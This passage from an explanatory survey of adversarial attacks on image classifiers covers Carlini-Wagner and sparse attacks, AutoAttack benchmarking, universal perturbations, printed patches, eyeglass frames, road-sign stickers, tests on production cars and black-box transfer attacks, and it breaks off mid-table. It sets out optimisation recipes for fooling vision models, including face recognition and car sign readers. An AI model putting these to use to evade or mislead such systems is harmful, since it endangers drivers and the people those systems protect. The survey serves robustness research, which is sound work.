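The scores here are logits, the inputs to softmax. The difference between them is the margin by which the target class is losing, so f is a margin loss. For the two-pixel image with "dog" as the target, f starts at 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0 and reaches 0 at the tie. The number κ sets how far the attack goes beyond a tie. With κ = 0, f stops decreasing at the tie, while with κ = 0.5 it keeps decreasing until "dog" leads by 0.5. Attackers use a larger κ when they want the model to be confident in the wrong label.

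The constant c now multiplies the label term instead of the perturbation size, as it did in the L-BFGS formula. The best solution is to leave the image unchanged if c is very small, while a very large c gives little weight to keeping the change small. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial image, and values above 1 always did, but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works using a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates. In their tests, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest achievable size 70% of the time.

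The choice of f matters because softmax probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the image when a model is nearly certain of the correct label. For cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image, compared with one half at the nearest adversarial image. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large soon afterwards. The logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, so one value of c can work for the whole search when f uses logits. For random target digits on MNIST, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed perturbations about 25% larger than the margin loss did. Three other formulas based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

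To keep pixels valid without clipping, the attack writes each value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a pixel value between 0 and 1. The best perturbations are so small, however, that rounding to whole colour steps can undo them. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result and, where necessary, repaired it by adjusting one value at a time. They counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the model.

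The L∞ norm depends only on the single largest change, so following its gradient shrinks that change but not one almost as large, and the search ends up alternating between the two. For the L∞ version of their attack, Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, then lower the threshold by a tenth and repeat until the attack fails.

They compared this version with the sign methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average L∞ norm of the successful perturbations. One step on the 0–255 pixel scale is about 0.004.

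| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Repeated sign steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

If the attacker only needs the model to be wrong, a single gradient is enough, and the extra work of the later methods gains nothing. Repeated steps matter when the attacker wants one particular label out of 1,000. The difference between repeated sign steps and the full Carlini-Wagner attack is much smaller, and the Carlini-Wagner attack took about ten times as long.

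The gains were larger under the L2 norm. The best earlier attack was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, computes the shortest path to another class, moves along it and repeats the calculation from there. Its average perturbation on ImageNet was 0.91, compared with 0.32 for Carlini and Wagner's. Defensive distillation had reportedly cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed because they were weak.

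Researchers now freely combine attack algorithms with different loss functions. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the margin loss and with cross-entropy, which left 46.8% and 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly labelled, respectively.

### Changing only a few pixels

All the attacks described so far spread a faint change across the picture. A sparse attack instead changes only a few pixels, but it can give them any colour. The L0 norm measures the size of the change by counting the changed pixels.

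Gradients are less useful for minimizing the number of changed pixels, because a pixel is either changed or not, with no slope between the two. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an early method, uses gradients to estimate how far changing each pair of pixels would push the model toward the target label, changes the best pair and repeats. On ImageNet it would have to compare tens of billions of pairs at every step. Carlini and Wagner instead started with a successful L2 attack that could change every pixel, froze the pixel that contributed least, attacked again with the rest, and continued until the attack failed. On average, changing 13 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels was enough to produce a randomly chosen label. On ImageNet it took 410 pixels out of about 89,000, a smaller fraction even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many labels.

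*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines why testing sparse robustness has required several attacks. The usual test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two versions of sparse PGD, which follow the gradient, with Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it helps. Each of the three attacks was the best on some models and far behind on others.

The paper attributes the problem to the size of a single change. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny adjustment, but a sparse attack may make a large one, such as turning a black pixel white. On nine defended CIFAR-10 models, the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet models, the correlation ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the prediction was nearly useless. The sign of the gradient was more useful. If each of a pixel's three colour values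 is set to 0 or full brightness, there are eight possible colours. On the same CIFAR-10 models, the sign gave the most damaging colour 26% to 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

The attack built on these measurements, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), starts with a random set of changed pixels and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose new pixels to change, favouring those the gradient ranks highly but leaving a lot to chance.
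2. Choose the same number of changed pixels to restore, following the gradient's ranking more closely.
3. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient indicate.
4. Run the model on the result and keep the swap only if the loss shows an improvement. If it doesn't, avoid proposing those pixels again until some other swap succeeds.

The last step matters most. When GRS accepted every swap without checking, between 9 and 29 percentage points more images survived.

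The next table gives the percentage of images that each model still labels correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The sparse PGD column shows results for the stronger of that attack's two versions.

| Model | Pixels changed | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | All three combined | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ attacks (WideResNet-28) | 20 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
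| CIFAR-10, trained on sparse attacks (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, trained on L∞ attacks (XCiT-S12) | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Across 18 such comparisons, GRS was significantly stronger than the combination in eight and significantly weaker in one, while using less than half the combination's maximum computation. The first row matters more to anyone relying on a defended model. Training on L∞ attacks left this network almost defenceless against an attacker who could recolour 20 pixels, and four similar networks did little better, with 3.4% to 8.5% of images surviving. The network trained on sparse attacks was far more robust.

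The L1 norm sits between these extremes. It adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, so the same total can come from a few large changes or many small ones. Attacks under this norm tend to concentrate on a few values, and Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether they have to. They kept the limit on the total and also capped how far any one colour value could move. On CIFAR-10 the limit on the total was 4, on the scale where full brightness is 1. An attack can reach that limit by changing only four values if there is no cap, but it has to change at least 32 if the cap is 32/255.

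Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, capping each change at 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate and reduced the largest single change by a median of 80%. These perturbations therefore look sparse more because of how the attacks search than because large changes are needed. Results varied more for models trained on adversarial images, so the finding may not apply to them.

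Shirian and colleagues also showed why PGD clips after every step. When they ran the attack without a cap and clipped only the finished perturbation, the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower than when they enforced the cap throughout. Clipping during the attack lets later steps move the lost change to other pixels.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, researchers had many attacks to choose from, which made defences hard to compare. They typically tested their own defences, choosing the step size, number of steps and loss themselves, and a poorly tuned attack made a defence look good. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) set out to build a test with nothing to tune. They identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as the two main weaknesses of PGD.

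Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, explores the permitted region with large steps, then refines the best result with smaller ones. Its first steps are 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. It checks progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps and then more often. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

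Cross-entropy fails on models that are extremely confident. Suppose a model's three highest scores are 5 for the correct class, then 3 and 1. If there are no other classes, the correct class has a probability of 0.87, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, an example of gradient masking. Croce and Hein's replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides one score gap by another:

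DLR = −(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and scores of 500, 300 and 100 give the same result. The value becomes positive once the model's answer is wrong.

Changing the loss made much more difference than changing the step size. Across 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, the best ordinary PGD setting with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with cross-entropy and to 48.53% with DLR. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly labelled, while a targeted version with DLR left none.

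AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, aiming for any wrong label.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with the same nine targets.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and ignores gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining them helps because they fail on different models, and even on one model they often break different images. On a defended CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB broke no images, the two Auto-PGD attacks left 39.99% and 32.34% of images correctly labelled, and Square Attack left 20.44%. Together they left 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the original paper.

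Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models whose outputs involve no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture that PGD nearly finds the worst case was therefore roughly right for the kind of network they had studied, but badly wrong for some later defences, which changed the loss surface that PGD climbs.

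The RobustBench leaderboard made AutoAttack the common test. Croce and colleagues run it themselves instead of accepting submitted scores, and if someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, they publish the lower score alongside the original. To keep a single automatic test meaningful, they accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without removing the adversarial images. However, the rules also exclude whole families of defences, including some that may work.

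The original paper listed 101 entries under the L∞ and L2 budgets, only six of them for ImageNet. In 2026, Bunzel analysed 186 models, including 30 for ImageNet, and wrote that AutoAttack was still widely accepted as a strong test.

A leaderboard score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search might succeed where AutoAttack failed. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in general.

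Square Attack had done far better than the gradient-based attacks on the network by Xiao and colleagues, which is suspicious because an attacker who can see the gradients should have the advantage. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack again from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached.

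For most listed models the remaining error is probably much smaller. On Mądry and colleagues' network, which many teams have attacked, the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 points. Tests that need less computation also come close on some well-trained models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD with the margin loss for most of their experiments, and noted that it tends to give figures only about one point higher than AutoAttack.

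The standard test treats the original label as correct for every image within the budget, a flaw that a stronger attack cannot fix. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the original label was wrong for roughly 10% of the images that AutoAttack produced against their best CIFAR-10 model. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. A model that labelled all these images as people do would therefore score about 90%, because the test would count its other answers as mistakes.

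## Perturbations that work on many images and through a camera

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture and deliver it as exact pixel values. Someone attacking a camera in the street can do neither, because they don't know what picture the camera will take, and printing, distance, angle and lighting all change the pixels before they reach the model. Researchers first worked on these two problems separately and then combined the solutions.

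### One perturbation for most images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a model's label on most of the images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a δ that satisfies two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) for at least a share r of all images x

Their algorithm builds the pattern up from a set of sample images:

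```
input: images x1 … xm, classifier C, budget ε, target share r

δ ← 0
repeat until δ changes the label of at least a share r of the images:
    for each image xi:
        if C(xi + δ) = C(xi):
            Δ ← smallest change for which C(xi + δ + Δ) ≠ C(xi)
            δ ← project δ + Δ back into the budget ε
return δ
```

For each image that still keeps its label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to estimate the smallest further change that would alter the label, then adds it to the shared perturbation. A change that works for one image can undo the effect on another, so the algorithm goes through the set of images several times.

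Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, with an L∞ budget of 10/255. They added the patterns to 50,000 other images. The table gives the share of those 50,000 images whose predicted label changed. All six networks date from 2015 or earlier.

| Network | Pattern computed on the same network | Pattern computed on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
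| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

These figures include images that the network had already labelled wrongly, so they overstate the loss of accuracy somewhat. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of new images. The new labels were concentrated in a few classes, although the algorithm did not target any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

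Training VGG-F further on a mixture of clean images and images altered with ten different universal patterns helped only a little. A new pattern computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%.

### Averaging over views

A universal perturbation still has to line up with the image pixel by pixel, and a faint pattern rarely survives being printed and photographed. In 2016, face-recognition researchers fooled a network by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 steps out of 255, but printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps. Kurakin and colleagues had some success that year with printed adversarial images, but photographed them almost straight on.

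Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the distortions in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), starts with a range of transformations that the attacker expects, such as rotations, changes of brightness and camera noise. It then looks for an image that produces the chosen label on average across that range:

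maximise E[log P(t | T(x′))] − λ · E[d(T(x′), T(x))]

Here T is a randomly drawn transformation, T(x′) is the picture that reaches the model, and P(t | T(x′)) is the model's probability for the attacker's label t. E is the average over all transformations. The distance d measures how different the altered picture looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises that difference.

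Computing the exact average would mean trying every possible view. At each step, the attack instead draws n transformations at random, computes the gradient for each and averages them:

g = (1/n) · [∇log P(t | T₁(x′)) + … + ∇log P(t | Tₙ(x′))]

The attack subtracts the gradient of the distance penalty and takes a PGD step in the resulting direction. Each gradient passes back through both the network and the transformation, so it is taken with respect to the printed image, the only thing the attacker controls.

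In this example, which uses invented numbers, an attacker can change two printed values, A and B, by up to 0.1 each, and a camera may see the print from the front, the left or the right. In every view, the attacker's label initially scores 0.3 below the correct one. The table shows how fast changing each value closes this gap, and how much of it two attacks close.

| View | Effect of raising A | Effect of raising B | Attack computed from the front (raise A, raise B) | EOT (lower A, raise B) |
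|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | +1 | +3 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Left | −3 | +2 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Right | −2 | +4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Average | −1.33 | +3 | +0.17 | +0.43 |

The attack computed from the front view succeeds only from the front. EOT lowers A because the average gradient for A is negative. It succeeds from the left and right but fails from the front. If the budget doubles to 0.2, EOT succeeds in all three views, while the front-view attack still fails from the left, as it would at any budget. Athalye and colleagues also found in practice that covering a wider range of views generally takes a larger perturbation.

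### The turtle and the baseball

For flat images, Athalye and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, along with changes of scale, position, brightness and noise. They altered 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target label. On average, the Inception v3 classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of random views.

For solid objects, they optimised the colours of the surface. Each transformation renders the object from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. In simulation, the attack succeeded in an average of 83.4% of views across 200 combinations of object and target label, though some combinations did much worse.

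They then made two of the objects with a colour 3D printer. The printer reproduced colours poorly, so they added random colour errors to the range of transformations, along with lighting from half to double the normal brightness. Out of 100 photographs of a turtle, Inception v3 labelled 82 "rifle", 16 something else and only 2 as a turtle. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly. The test covered only two objects, photographed by people walking around them, but it refuted the idea that a change of viewpoint reliably destroys an adversarial image.

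### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, combined EOT with universality and gave up on hiding the change. A patch completely replaces part of the picture and may have any colours. The attack averages over random background images and positions as well as rotations and sizes:

maximise E[log P(t | A(p, x, l, T))]

The function A transforms the patch p and pastes it into image x at location l. Because x varies, the finished patch doesn't depend on any particular scene.

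In the best-known demonstration, the VGG16 network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests, such patches worked far better than a pasted photograph of a real toaster, so their effect did not come only from looking like a toaster. The sticker was weaker against a phone app whose model the team had not used to optimise it, and had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

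Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits how classifiers learn. Each training photograph has one label, even if it shows several objects, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent one. They expected a system that finds and labels objects separately to report a toaster at the patch without changing its labels for the rest of the scene. This matters for road signs because a car's software has to find a sign before it can read it.

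Anyone can see a patch, but its signal is strong enough to survive printing, and the attacker doesn't need to know the scene, lighting or camera angle in advance. One person can also design a patch and distribute it for others to print. Brown and colleagues argue that visibility often doesn't hinder the attacker much, since many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and people who notice a patch may take it for art.

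An ordinary patch by the road affects every passing vehicle, so someone may discover it before the intended victim arrives. To avoid this, *TPatch* (2024) proposes a patch that takes effect only when the attacker triggers it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts the pattern on the camera instead, so the object itself looks normal, but the attacker needs access to the camera.

### Eyeglass frames

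The researchers who measured the printing errors worked around them by restricting the attack to eyeglass frames, where strong colours look normal. They printed patterned frames, which covered roughly 6% of the face image, on glossy paper for about 22 cents a pair. So that the pattern would still work once printed, they optimised it over many photographs of the wearer, moved the frames slightly at each step, and penalised abrupt colour changes and colours the printer could not reproduce.

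Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The networks failed to identify the wearers in 80% to 100% of the photographs, although one wearer needed larger frames to reach 80%. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. When the system accepted a match only above a confidence threshold, the success rates for those two fell to zero, and the rate for one of the others fell from 88% to 48%.

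The experiments all took place indoors at a fixed distance, and the wearers kept a neutral expression. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later reported more robust and less conspicuous eyeglass frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019).

### Stickers on road signs

Road signs are a harder target because the distance and angle keep changing as a car approaches. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised the perturbation using both real photographs of signs and synthetic transformations, because simulated distortions can miss physical effects. The researchers used a mask to confine the changes to chosen areas of the sign. They found the most vulnerable areas by first running an attack under the L1 norm, which concentrates the changes, and then covered those areas with black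 and white stickers shaped to look like graffiti.

They photographed each altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. They also filmed signs from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier labeled the stop sign as the speed limit sign the attacker had chosen.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Still photographs | Video frames |
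|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN (US signs) | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti text | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN (mostly German signs) | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves and had full access to them. They also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With less careful, randomised cropping, the abstract stickers' success rate fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

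No one crops the images from a car's camera, so the car uses an object detector, which searches the whole frame and draws a labelled box around each object it finds. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the leading detectors still recognised the altered signs. Within about two months, Eykholt and colleagues had a version of their attack that fooled a detector called YOLO.

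Later work has tried to make altered signs less conspicuous. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts the pattern along the edge of the sign and reports close to 80% success in physical white-box tests, though the tests used A4 prints, which are much smaller than real signs. Another method, AdvWT, makes adversarial signs look worn. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, 32 people rated its images nearly as natural as pictures of signs with real damage.

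### Tests on production cars

Almost all of these attacks were developed on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested printed attacks from earlier papers on the sign recognition built into production cars. The attacks were meant to stop the car from noticing a sign. Some worked every time against certain functions of a commercial system, but they didn't transfer reliably between systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier papers had suggested.

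The paper's main explanation is "spatial memorization". Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory even when the sign is out of the camera's view. This goes beyond ordinary object tracking, which links detections from frame to frame and drops an object soon after it goes out of view.

If a car remembers the signs it has detected, hiding a sign from it becomes much harder and making it see a false one becomes much easier. Suppose the car gets 20 chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and a hiding attack works 90% of the time. If the chances are independent, the attack hides the sign on all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9 to the power 20), and a single failure is enough for the car to remember the sign. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once, so even if it works just 10% of the time, it succeeds in 88% of approaches. Real frames resemble one another,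 so the true figures would be less extreme. A system that waits for several matching detections would also be harder to fool with a false sign.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier road-sign results. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would take a majority vote over the frames, so an attack that succeeds in 84.8% of them would easily win the vote. In a car with sign memory, the remaining 15.2% matter more, because one correct reading of "stop" could be enough for the car to remember the sign.

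Memory may not explain all of the failures. The manufacturers don't publish their models, so the attackers had to use patterns computed for other models. Some of these patterns would probably have failed even on a single frame. Differences in cameras and image processing could also have weakened them. These causes are hard to separate by testing a finished car.

Other attacks create false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to design patterns that sign-recognition systems classify as real signs. A car that stores the signs it detects might keep acting on a false one after passing it. The poor overall results of attacks that hide signs therefore don't show that commercial systems resist physical attacks in general.

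An attack can also fool the sign reader without making the car drive dangerously. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes that researchers have studied individual attacks extensively but know much less about how different kinds of attack change the behaviour of real vehicle hardware. The paper therefore uses 13-second test runs to measure how far an attack shifts the vehicle's control signals and how much it slows the system down. In some newer driving systems, one network turns camera images directly into a planned path, and attackers can optimise a patch to change that path.

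*Off the Rails* (2026) optimised a patch to cause collisions. On one recorded drive, it caused them with all four planners tested, while a patch with a random texture left collision rates unchanged. But over the full set of drives, the patch reduced one planner's performance by at most 3.3%. Digital perturbations badly degraded that planner, so it probably resisted the patch because it is hard to make one printed pattern work everywhere.

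## Attacking a model whose internals are hidden

Companies that sell image recognition rarely publish their models' weights, so an attacker can't compute the models' gradients directly. The attacker can instead compute an adversarial image on a surrogate model and submit it to the target, hoping that it transfers. Or the attacker can send the target many slightly different images and work out from its answers which changes help. Some of the most efficient attacks combine the two methods.

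### Early evidence of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in the same experiments that revealed adversarial images. They split the MNIST training digits in two, trained small networks on each half, and made adversarial digits that always fooled one network. Those digits fooled networks trained on the other half only 5% to 8% of the time. A perturbation just strong enough to fool one network is often slightly too weak to fool another. When the researchers strengthened the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same strength caused errors on less than 3% of digits.

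An attacker may have no training data for a surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, solved this by using the target's own answers as training labels:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind.
2. Submit them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. For each image x, create a new one, x + λ · sign(∇F(x)), where F is the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave x.
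5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set.

Step 4 moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the surrogate's output, so the target's labels for the new images help locate the boundaries between its classes. Surrogates trained on random noise learned nothing useful. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

The first target was a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, hosted by the company MetaMind. The researchers started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and trained a surrogate that was only 67.00% accurate, but 78.72% of the adversarial digits computed on it fooled MetaMind's model. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits instead raised the rate to 84.24%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that similar attacks, with simpler surrogates and 800 queries, fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19% and 88.94% of inputs.

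These rates are less impressive than they look, because the budget against MetaMind was 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range, and the researchers had created the target models through their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers trained the Google service on their own data, unlike Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own large collection.

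In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues used 100 photographs to test how well adversarial images transfer between five ImageNet networks. Untargeted images computed on one network fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. The perturbations were strong, typically shifting colour values by about 23 of the 255 steps. The team also attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. They judged that 57% of the targeted images computed on VGG-16 received Clarifai labels unrelated to the picture.

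### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

Getting another network to give the attacker's chosen label was far harder. Liu and colleagues' targeted images always produced that label on the surrogate but did so at most 4% of the time on other networks.

To see why, the team altered one photograph along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and mapped the labels that each network gave to the results. The region of correctly labeled images had a similar shape for all five networks, but farther from the photograph, the labels differed from network to network. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region that the networks share, whereas a targeted attack has to reach a particular region that may lie elsewhere in each network. Each map also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attack limited to those two directions could not reach most labels.

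Liu and colleagues' solution was to attack an ensemble of surrogates together:

minimise −log(α₁p₁(t) + … + αₖpₖ(t))

Here pᵢ(t) is surrogate i's probability for the chosen label t, and the weights α add up to 1. With four surrogates, the fifth network gave the chosen label to 11% of images when it was GoogLeNet, 24% when it was VGG-16, and 38% to 46% when it was one of the three ResNets. The ResNets were probably fooled most often because the ensemble always included the other two ResNets. On Clarifai, the share of images with a label close to the chosen one rose from 2% to 18%.

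### What raises transfer

Researchers have since proposed more than a hundred ways to improve transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested them under the same conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each target mislabelled. VGG-16 and Inception-v3, like the surrogate, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

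| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Repeated sign steps | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Momentum and shifting | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 |
| Momentum and internal features (FIA) | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 33.1 |
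| Momentum and internal features (BFA) | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| Momentum and four surrogates | (surrogate) | (surrogate) | 32.2 | 65.3 |

Repeated steps fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images, compared with 49.2% for a single step, but the resulting perturbations transferred less well to other networks. The extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks don't share, much as a model can overfit its training data. The other methods in the table are all designed to prevent this.

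**Momentum** adds up the gradients from successive steps:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attack then moves each pixel value according to the sign of g instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. Dividing each gradient by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, gives every step equal weight. If a pixel's scaled gradients are +0.2, +0.3 and −0.1 and μ is 1, the total after three steps is still +0.4, so the pixel value keeps rising. A brief reversal is more likely to come from a local irregularity in the surrogate than from a feature it shares with the target.

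**Random resizing** shrinks or enlarges the image and pads it to a fixed size before each gradient calculation. As in expectation over transformation, the perturbation then has to work when its pixels don't line up exactly with the network's filters. It may also spread the attack over more of the object. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) gives the example of a snake photograph where one network attends mainly to the belly and another to the head and tail. An attack that damaged only the belly would leave intact the parts that the second network mainly uses.

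With **shifting**, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on copies of the image moved by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. But in a convolutional network, shifting the image shifts its gradient by roughly the same amount, so blurring one gradient gives nearly the same result as averaging many. In Wang and colleagues' tests, shifting lowered the attack's success rate on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%, but raised it from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that tries to remove perturbations before classification. This may be because smooth perturbations are harder to remove.

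**Attacking internal features** means changing the numbers in a middle layer instead of the final scores. Wang and colleagues argue that different networks are more alike in these layers. FIA estimates how much each feature matters by averaging gradients over copies of the image with random parts masked, then suppresses the important ones. BFA also tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other networks are likely to use. On ViT, FIA did slightly worse than momentum alone, while BFA did more than three times as well, so the choice of features matters a lot.

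The strongest method, OPS, averages over many random transformations and small random perturbations. It fooled ViT on 90.6% of images and Swin on 96.3%. Wang and colleagues warn that many recent attacks are stronger because they compute far more gradients, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. They also found that several newer methods did worse than older ones, which the papers introducing the newer methods had often left out of their comparisons.

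Targeted transfer has improved too. L2T, which learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step, made VGG-16 output the attacker's chosen label on 80.5% of images and ViT on 41.5%. Its success rate was 0.2% against a network trained on adversarial images. OPS reached 45.2% on that network, but no other targeted method exceeded 0.3%.

### Testing only on similar networks

For years, researchers mostly measured transfer between convolutional networks, which made attacks look more general than they were. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 targets of four types, again at 16/255. The table shows what percentage of the images that fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, also fooled each target. LinBP ignores some of the surrogate's non-linear steps when computing gradients, and SGM gives more weight to the shortcut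 connections that let signals skip layers.

| Target | PGD | Random resizing | LinBP | SGM |
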